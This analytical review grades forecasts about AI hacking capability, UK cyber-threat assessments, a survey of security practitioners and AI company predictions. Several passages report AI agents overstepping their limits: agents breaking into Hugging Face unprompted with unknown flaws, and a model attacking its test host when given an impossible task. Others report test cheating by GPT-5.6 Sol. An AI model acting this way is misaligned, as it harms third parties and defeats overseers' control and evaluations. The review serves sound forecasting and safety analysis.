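AI models' hacking abilities have repeatedly grown faster than estimated trends. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but warned readers not to treat its findings as a forecast. By February 2026, the institute had internally revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises expected growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

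Epoch AI found a similar jump using a different measure, an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In July, Epoch AI added that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the line.

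The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. The evidence for a jump in their ability to find flaws is weaker. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage for the search, so older models might have found many of them on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

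The day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Epoch AI argued that people should have expected models to be capable of the attack, which used at least three previously unknown flaws. On several independent benchmarks, the best models could already find flaws in real code and turn them into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered new flaws in widely used software during testing by Irregular. It could also consistently take over UK AISI's simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days.

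This argument came after the event, when it is easy to pick out the evidence that pointed the right way. But the evidence was mostly public beforehand, and Epoch AI had published its index in June. The claim is also modest, since Epoch AI said the details would have been hard to predict and treated the model's decision to attack as a separate matter from its ability. A forecaster who extended the older trend from 2025 would have expected this level of skill months later than it arrived, so the warning came from testing the newest models.

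### Ability and choice

To predict the number of break-ins from agents' skill, a forecaster also needs to know how often agents have the opportunity and how often they take it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year in which an agent could reach the internet. If 1% of the agents try to break into an outside system and 5% of attempts succeed, there will be five break-ins. If the agents improve until 60% of attempts succeed, there will be 60. But if better training also reduces the share of agents that try from 1% to 0.05%, there will be only three.

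Capability trends cover only how often agents succeed when they try something. The share of agents that try depends on their instructions, whether the task is possible, and what they expect to happen if somebody notices. Developers also train models to change that share, so it can fall while ability rises. In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI incident, for example, newer models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5. In UK AISI's tests of self-replication skills, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute had no evidence of any model attempting self-replication spontaneously. Extending that trend would give a forecast of ability in 2026, but not of how often models would attempt it.

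There is some evidence about the choices agents make, but it rarely forms a trend. In its June evaluation, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. UK AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model had responded by trying to get into the system running the test. Together with the hacking scores, these two findings would have given a reader good reason to worry about a test full of impossible tasks. They would not have been enough to put a date or a probability on the risk, partly because METR thought the wording of its prompts could affect how often models cheated.

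METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, and took it as a sign that the company would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. The Hugging Face activity began less than two weeks later, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice it.

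## Government assessments and policy professionals

A trend line gives a number and a date. Governments mostly publish words such as "unlikely", which readers can interpret as they please. British officials have partly solved this by assigning a range of probabilities to each word, so outsiders can grade their predictions. Three British documents make dated predictions about AI and security:

- the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, on AI that creates text, images and other content;
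- the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, which covers the following two years;
- the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that helps organisations defend themselves against hacking. Unlike most forecasters, its analysts can draw on classified intelligence.

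### Putting numbers on words

All three documents use the same scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Events that officials call "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so a company that makes no preparations for them has misread the term. "Realistic possibility" is also easy to misread, because it sounds like a small chance but means nearly even odds.

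The scale is too coarse at low probabilities to be much use for disasters, because "remote chance" covers both 5% and 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference. Officials can also avoid the scale. In 2023 the UK government wrote that by 2026 AI-generated media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", which can't be scored because "could" doesn't give a probability.

An official forecast can sound more or less certain by the time it reaches the public. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC called it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) On the official scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%. But the headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), has the UK "facing" such attacks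 within two years, as if they were certain. The text of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) begins by calling them likely, which on the official scale would be only 55 to 75%.

### The four "unlikely" predictions

The three documents contain four predictions that officials called simply "unlikely". These are the most useful to grade because each could easily have turned out differently.

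| Event called unlikely | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | October 2023 | did not happen |
| AI development slows down in the period to 2025 | October 2023 | did not happen |
| Attackers achieve "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | no widely reported case in time |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | disputed |

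The first prediction holds up whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of that year. Even in the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, people made a few of the decisions.

The second prediction is more impressive than it looks now, because at the end of 2024 people in the field were seriously arguing about whether progress had stalled. Epoch AI's capabilities index was in fact rising faster then than before.

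The third was right but vague. The NCSC did not define "advanced use" beyond giving the example of generating advanced malware. The deadline covered only the first of the assessment's two years, and the spying campaign took place in the second. For later years, the NCSC saw only a realistic possibility that attackers would need less expertise, data and money.

A table in the same assessment was more specific and probably less accurate. It gave the NCSC's estimates of how much AI would help with each stage of an attack over the two years. For moving between machines inside a network, the NCSC expected "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. That looks too low for a state-sponsored group whose AI agent did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate. But an agent that saves a skilled group some labour hasn't necessarily given it new abilities, and the NCSC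 did not define "minimal" in the assessment.

### Fully automated attacks

The fourth prediction matters most for AI agents. The NCSC judged "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and added that skilled cyber actors "will need to remain in the loop." These statements don't quite agree, because "unlikely" leaves about a three-in-ten chance of full automation, while "will need to" rules it out.

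The Hugging Face break-in came fourteen months later. The agents used previously unknown flaws and nobody guided them, so the break-in is best described as an advanced attack with no skilled person directing it.

However, the NCSC was writing about attackers, and OpenAI was not trying to attack anyone. OpenAI had also switched off its classifiers, which users of a public product can't do. There is no documented case of criminals or spies launching an advanced attack and leaving all of it to an agent. So a grader could reasonably say that the prediction about attackers still stands, but that the claim that a skilled person must stay involved has failed. The second matters more to network defenders, because an agent that needs no supervision can attack at any hour and at any scale.

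The prediction about full automation is the one most worth testing, but an executive who read only the assessment's summary would have missed it. None of the six key judgements mentions full automation, and five of them contain the words "almost certainly".

At 30%, the middle of the range, each of the first three predictions has a squared gap of 0.09. If the fourth event counts as having happened, its gap is 0.49 and the average is 0.19. If it doesn't happen by the deadline, the average is 0.09. Neither outcome would show that the officials were badly calibrated. One event in four is 25%, which is just inside the range for "unlikely", and if each event had an independent 30% chance, there would be a 24% chance that none happened. Three of the four predictions concern nearly the same question, how much of an attack AI can do, so the set amounts to fewer than four separate tests.

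### Did AI increase the number of attacks?

In January 2024 the NCSC called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Official figures seem like the obvious way to check this. The NCSC's years run from September to August.

| Year to August | Incidents handled by the NCSC | "Nationally significant" incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
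| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The first total comes from the NCSC, which had handled 371 incidents the year before. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives the 2025 figures and the 89, and Constantin reports the 2026 figures. "Nationally significant" covers the top three levels of the NCSC's severity scale, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

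In late 2025, the prediction looked right, because the number of incidents that the NCSC classed as nationally significant had more than doubled. A year later, that number was below its 2024 level. The total number of incidents barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the share classed as nationally significant rose from 21% to 48%. Attacks may have become more serious, or the NCSC may have become more willing to use the label.

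The 2026 figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier comments by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. Tabahriti (2026) reported in April that the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate, it would have handled more than 130 between September and April, well above the 80 it later reported for the whole year. Horne may have been using an older average, or the agency may have changed how it counts. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives another official count from June, which presumably includes less serious attacks.

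Even a perfectly consistent series would not show whether the NCSC was right, because it would count attacks both with and without AI. The NCSC's claim compares the actual threat with what it would have been if attackers had no AI, which nobody can observe. In the 2024 assessment, the NCSC proposed treating increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. By that test, the decrease in 2026 would suggest that they hadn't, even though the spying campaign happened that year.

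The NCSC could have made a testable prediction, for example that investigators would find evidence of AI use in at least a tenth of the incidents it handled in 2025. To check this, it would have needed to record AI use in each incident.

The NCSC's view that attackers would mostly improve their existing methods has better support. In the year to August 2026, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and tricking people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But this is weak evidence about AI, since a phishing message counts as phishing whether an AI or a person wrote it.

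### Predictions that could hardly fail

Several other judgements were so safe that readers could learn very little from them. The 2023 paper called it almost certain that companies would release larger and better language models, which would have been wrong only if the whole industry had stopped doing so. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, a forecast that can't realistically fail because only universal access would count against it.

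Safe predictions add no new information, but they can make a forecaster's record look much better than it is. If a grader counts the automated attack as having happened, the four "unlikely" predictions average 0.19. Adding ten predictions at 97.5% that all come true would cut the average to about 0.05.

Safe statements can still be useful. For example, a security manager may need an official document to persuade a sceptical finance director that attacks will get worse. But when such a statement comes true, that is no reason to trust the agency's riskier forecasts.

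### New risks and AI acting on its own

In 2023 the UK government wrote that generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" by 2025. This was broadly right, since the best-known harms were faster or cheaper versions of fraud, hacking and fakery. In the same paper, the government said that unanticipated threats were almost certain to emerge. Together the two statements allow for nearly any outcome, because a new threat would confirm the second without clearly contradicting the first.

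Apart from the sentence about automated hacking, the paper does not discuss AI systems that act on their own. It comes closest when it mentions "mishap" and unexpected risks from AI's unpredictability. It defines a threat as involving "an actor with intent", and the Hugging Face break-in had no human attacker who fitted that description. The paper is an annex with a limited scope and a deadline of 2025, so it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. But a department still using the paper's list of risks in 2026 would have had no category for that year's most surprising incidents.

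The NCSC's assessments have a similar gap, for a more understandable reason. The agency's job is to warn about people who attack British organisations, and its categories are states, criminals, hackers for hire and activists. A company whose own test agent escapes its control fits none of these categories. Officials also still emphasise existing attack methods. Horne said in November 2026 that the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

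### What is still open

Several of the May 2025 predictions have not yet reached their deadline. The exact date is unclear because "to 2027" could mean up to the start of that year or until 31 December 2027.

| Prediction | Term used | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps skilled attackers find and exploit unknown flaws | highly likely | AI can do it, but much of the public evidence is from defenders |
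| Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade detection and attack more targets | highly likely | the 2025 spying campaign fits the second part |
| Criminals use AI more | highly likely | very probably true, and a safe prediction |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even faster | almost certain | measurable, but the NCSC set no figure |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences don't keep up | realistic possibility | no agreed measure |

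The first row shows that a capability can arrive without the expected harm. ABC News reported that in late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after an AI-assisted search found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Finding such flaws no longer seems to be the obstacle to exploiting them. But in November Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the increase in discovered flaws.

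The NCSC also handled surprises differently in its assessments. In January 2024 it assumed that no significant breakthrough would occur in "transformative AI", which it defined as advanced AI with a transformative impact on society. That definition is so loose that the agency could have blamed almost any error on a breakthrough. In May 2025 it dropped the assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on its scale means a 55 to 75% probability. This was more honest, and it also gave readers a reason to doubt the rest of the assessment, including the forecast about full automation.

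The NCSC described its 2025 assessment as building on the one from 2024, but did not report in it how the earlier predictions had turned out. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in November, extends the period to 2028. On 1 December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh followed with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It makes sense for an agency to update its views this quickly, but the older predictions still need grading at their original deadlines.

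The new prediction of an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure is a clear improvement, because it describes an event that either happens or doesn't. Investigators will still have to decide how much AI makes malware "AI-powered", and the victim will have to let them publish their findings. Other recent warnings are less precise. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. In November Horne spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the scale, and the warning has no end date.

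### What 111 practitioners expected

These assessments give an agency's agreed view, which can hide a lot of disagreement among the people who work on security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed such people individually for *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST, the think tank that graded the 2026 break-ins for severity, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the 111 respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

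The group is unusually senior and hard for researchers to reach, but it doesn't represent national security officials as a whole, because more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so the survey isn't fully independent of that institute's expert panel.

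About 63% of respondents thought that systems resembling artificial general intelligence would exist by 2032, and 80% by 2035. Their main worry was misuse by adversaries, which 72% put among the top three threats to US national security. Automated disinformation came second. They also expected AI to help attackers before it helped defenders. The NCSC is more optimistic. It believes defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest enough, because they control the systems that attackers are trying to enter.

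The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili described the respondents at the launch as "very confident" that this would happen. The median doesn't support that description, since 33% would be "unlikely" on the British scale. A careless reader could also mistake the 87% for the probability itself.

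Even an unlikely catastrophe can pose an unacceptable risk. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at least as high as the most they would accept.

### A survey on the eve of a shock

The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The agents' unauthorised activity had begun about a week earlier, so it was under way when people responded in the final week. The earlier break-ins by Claude and Gemini were not yet public either. The respondents' judgements may have been reasonable given the evidence they had, though it was months out of date.

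The survey is valuable as a baseline because respondents answered it a few days before they learned of a serious attack that nobody had ordered. At that point, their leading concern was misuse. If IST had asked in August, many would probably have remembered being more worried about runaway agents than they were.

However, Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili pointing out that the survey opened right after the release of Claude Mythos, so its baseline level of worry about AI and hacking was probably already higher than usual. IST had begun developing the questions in January, before that release. To measure how much the Hugging Face break-in changed opinions, IST would have to ask the same people the same questions again, and even then it would struggle to separate the break-in's effect from that of everything else that happened over the summer.

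The break-in doesn't show whether the 33% forecast was accurate, either. If the risk were the same every year, 33% over ten years would be about 4% a year, so a loss of control within days of the survey would have been quite surprising. But OpenAI could still switch its agents off, and many respondents were presumably imagining something much harder to reverse.

In the survey's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote that experts could not agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Hugging Face announced the attack against it three days before an alert led OpenAI to start stopping its agents.

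## Public statements by AI companies, analysts and sceptics

Company leaders make predictions in interviews, blog posts and policy papers. Unlike British officials, they have no agreed scale for words such as "likely", but some give deadlines, so outsiders can grade those predictions in much the same way. These are the main company statements about what agents and the models behind them would do.

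| Statement | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: models could "replicate and survive in the wild" | 2024 | "anywhere from 2025 to 2028" | no documented case; open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: agents "may" join the workforce | January 2025 | end of 2025 | partly right for programming, mostly wrong elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | wrong |
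| Amodei: Anthropic's models "may" reach its next danger level | March 2025 | end of 2025 | Anthropic adopted the safeguards in May 2025 |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" emerges | March 2025 | early 2027 | open |
| OpenAI: "upcoming models" reach the High level in biology | June 2025 | none | right, by OpenAI's own rating |
| Amodei: AI replaces the work of software engineers | January 2026 | January 2027 | open |
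| Jack Clark, Anthropic: at least a 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor | May 2026 | end of 2028 | open |

### Ninety percent of the code

The best known of these predictions came from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 10 March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

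He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the prediction wasn't close. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude began its answer with an F. It estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) covers more than 400 companies and puts the average share of AI-written code at 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% for the second. These figures are rough, because DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work and the programmers reported the shares themselves, but they are still far below 90% more than a year after the prediction.

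On the most charitable reading, Amodei meant Anthropic's code. Even so, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the prediction probably false in October 2025. Redwood estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, though a few teams had reached 90%. The company-wide figure might have come close to 90% if it included every throwaway script, but most people wouldn't count those.

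Amodei, however, told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He changed this to "on many teams" only when the interviewer followed up, and journalists reported the first version.

Amodei's prediction was clearly wrong, but at Anthropic, which makes Claude, it was early rather than baseless. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this a conservative count, partly because some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Redwood had guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months rather than six, which now looks about right. It also interpreted Amodei's words as giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, so the failed prediction has a squared error of 0.42.

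Anthropic staff have made bolder claims. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Cherny also put AI's share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%". LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic sells coding tools and benefits from such claims.

The share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, and Redwood guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. DX found that the median change programmers submitted grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain.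 In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI gave them about four times the output, and Anthropic suspects this is also too high.

### Agents at work

In January 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as VentureBeat (2025) reported. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, was more definite, saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

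A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Newport was right about most office work but too harsh about programming. He described coding agents such as Claude Code as achievements of previous years, but Anthropic launched Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, after Altman's post. The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. So agents did start to change the output of at least one company that year, although that company builds them. Altman wrote "may", so under strict grading no outcome could have made his statement wrong. Weil's version was testable and should mostly be judged wrong.

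At Davos in January 2026, Amodei repeated a forecast that AI would take over the work of software engineers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years (Fortune, 2026). The first deadline is close, but in Anthropic's June account, engineers still choose the goals, direct the agents and review the results. The first prediction will probably fail unless "the work" means only typing the code.

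### Warnings about dangerous capabilities

Amodei said in a 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he thought models might reach the "replicate and survive in the wild" level "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". Headlines such as This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able...* gave only the earliest year. A prediction-market question, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates...*, also used only the first year of the range, and it could resolve "yes" if Amodei himself announced that models had met the condition.

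His actual estimate has two years left. It was about ability, so the lack of a documented escape doesn't show it was wrong. In UK AISI's tests of the separate skills involved, the success rate had risen to 60% by 2025, which suggests the estimate was at least reasonable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a better record when warning about their own next models. In the March 2025 conversation, Amodei said of ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's danger scale, "We may actually hit that this year." A model at that level could let an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, though it had not established that the model had reached ASL-3.

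On 18 June 2025 OpenAI gave a similar warning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that company executives said forthcoming models would reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that "we expect upcoming models to reach 'High' capability levels", according to Dataconomy. The warning had no deadline, which would normally make it impossible to prove wrong, but OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology a month later. It has since done the same for GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI warned about cybersecurity in December 2025, and in February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category.

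These warnings were more accurate than the outside forecast. In the AI Digest survey, completed by January 2025, the median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for weapons of this kind during the year. OpenAI had an advantage because it could test models that outsiders couldn't use, and because it waited until June.

But OpenAI also assigned the ratings, so it was predicting its own decision. It can "treat" a model as High without proof that the model is dangerous. The only large laboratory trial of beginners used models from summer 2025 and found no significant benefit. OpenAI correctly predicted how it would respond to the risk, but there is much less evidence about how large the risk was.

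### Powerful AI by early 2027

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compared several versions of the most ambitious company forecast in November 2025. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the advice, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic credited the blog post's forecast to an essay by Amodei, but he had written there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

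That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was perhaps 70 or 80% confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years, which would be March 2029 at the latest. Anthropic's public statements therefore differed on whether powerful AI by early 2027 was likely or only possible.

Anthropic describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood turned this into three abilities that someone could check:

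- doing AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
- doing virtually all the remote research work of any one company, in most scientific fields;
- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will count the forecast as wrong. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance, and put its own estimate at 6%. With those probabilities, Anthropic's squared error will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood's will be 0.0036 if it doesn't arrive and 0.88 if it does.

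To get an answer before 2027, Redwood worked out what Anthropic should expect to happen in the meantime. It did this by compressing the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day of work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
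| December 2026 | not given here | virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | not given here | powerful AI exists |

Redwood itself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row.

Progress has been faster than Redwood expected, but how close it came to Anthropic's forecast depends on the measure. Redwood estimates how long a task AI can do inside a company by halving METR's 50% time horizon. Halving METR's November result of about 40 hours gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is past the schedule's March row but well short of its June row, so progress is at least five months behind schedule.

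The speed-up looks quite different, because by Redwood's conversion Anthropic would already be past the September row. Redwood guessed that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster, and the AI Futures Project derived the same figure, 1.7 times, from METR's November study of Anthropic. But the conversion is a guess, METR's range was wide, and AI may also have helped with parts of research other than engineering. Task length is probably the safer guide, because it needs fewer assumptions.

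Redwood said in advance that it would raise its estimate for early 2027 to about 15% if June 2026 matched the table. The evidence now seems to justify an estimate above 6%, but full automation of research engineering by the end of December would still require a very large jump.

OpenAI has announced a similar aim of automated AI research by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented this as an internal goal and said the company might be "quite wrong" about the date. Without a probability attached, the goal is hard to score as a forecast.

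### Saying that the risk is low

A company that calls its risk low is predicting that a disaster probably won't happen. A year without one would do little to confirm the prediction, so a grader has to examine the company's reasons for it.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that, as of July 2026, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought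 the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

This makes the reassurance much less durable, because each new model weakens a case based on limited ability, whereas good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve. A month after the review, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, so a claim about July 2026 could be out of date by the time anyone checks it.

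Earlier that year, Anthropic had to revise a reassurance about what Claude had believed during its break-ins. Amodei had acknowledged the underlying problem in March 2025, saying that companies and governments can test a model before release, but "there's no way to be sure" what it can do until perhaps a million people are using it.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, publishes predictions each year. For 2025, he predicted that agents would be endlessly hyped but remain "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

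Marcus's prediction was right about general-purpose agents, and more accurate than what Altman and Weil had said about the same year. But programming is hardly a very narrow use, and by late 2025 many professionals were relying on coding agents. The word "possibly" also makes his prediction hard to prove wrong, much as "may" does for Altman's. Overall, the prediction deserves a grade of mostly right. His doubt about reliability still has some support, since Claude Opus 4.6 could solve most of METR's longest tasks but few of them consistently.

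Marcus's broader claim has held up less well. He told Newport that large language models would never deliver what companies had promised from agents, which he described as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". The claim has no deadline, so it can't yet be confirmed, but events in 2026 count against it. Agents built on language models completed software tasks that would take a person about a week. They also found previously unknown security flaws and used them to break into a company.

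Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more moderate. He thought the industry was making "overpredictions" and preferred to speak of the decade of the agent rather than the year. That was a sensible correction in 2025, but a ten-year forecast is consistent with nearly any pace of progress.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Most of this can't be scored yet. One of their more concrete predictions is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. They set no deadline, so the prediction can be proven wrong but not confirmed. The closest available test is Metaculus's comparison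 of bots and professional forecasters, which covers many subjects besides geopolitics. The prediction holds so far, since the bots only tied with the professionals in summer 2026, but they had been 20 points behind a year earlier.

Newport responded to the failed predictions of 2025 by writing "Enough of the predictions" in January 2026 and proposing to react only to what AI could already do. This approach would protect people from hype, but it would also have left them unprepared for the break-ins of summer 2026. Those used hacking skills that were improving quickly and that forecasters had, if anything, underestimated.

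### An investor's yearly list

Investors and market analysts also publish predictions, usually as an annual list. The State of AI Report is one of the few whose publisher grades every prediction, and its record is 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, from the research firm Forrester, reviews only "some of" the firm's hits and misses, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

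Nathan Benaich produces the State of AI Report with Air Street Capital, his venture capital firm (Data Phoenix, 2023). The report's predictions have no probabilities, but for 2020 outsiders' estimates can substitute for them. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 outsiders estimated how many of that year's eight predictions would succeed. Their median estimate was four, which implies roughly even odds on average, and five succeeded. This result is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one year and predates modern agents.

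Five of the graded predictions in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* concern agents built on language models:

| Prediction | Published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agents set records in a complex environment | 2023 | miss |
| A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an "AI Scientist" | 2024 | hit |
| Agents account for over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising spending on AI agents reaches $5 billion | 2025 | miss |
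| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 2025 | partial |
| A deepfake or agent-driven attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | 2025 | partial |

One of the five predictions was fully correct. Counting partly correct predictions as half gives a score of 40%, below the report's overall 57%. Five predictions are too few to show that agents are especially hard to forecast.

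The last "partial" rating seems generous. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks in September 2026, but the prediction was mainly about an attack triggering such a debate, and no attack was shown to have done so. The "partial" rating for scientific discovery may be too strict, if mathematics counts as science. Its explanation mentions three research systems whose findings experts hadn't broadly accepted as significant, but omits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

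Some older grades also look lenient. In 2022 the report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment. It counted Anthropic's fundraising of up to $4 billion as a hit, although Anthropic was already a commercial AI developer. Changing that grade to a miss would lower the share of full hits only from 48% to 46%.

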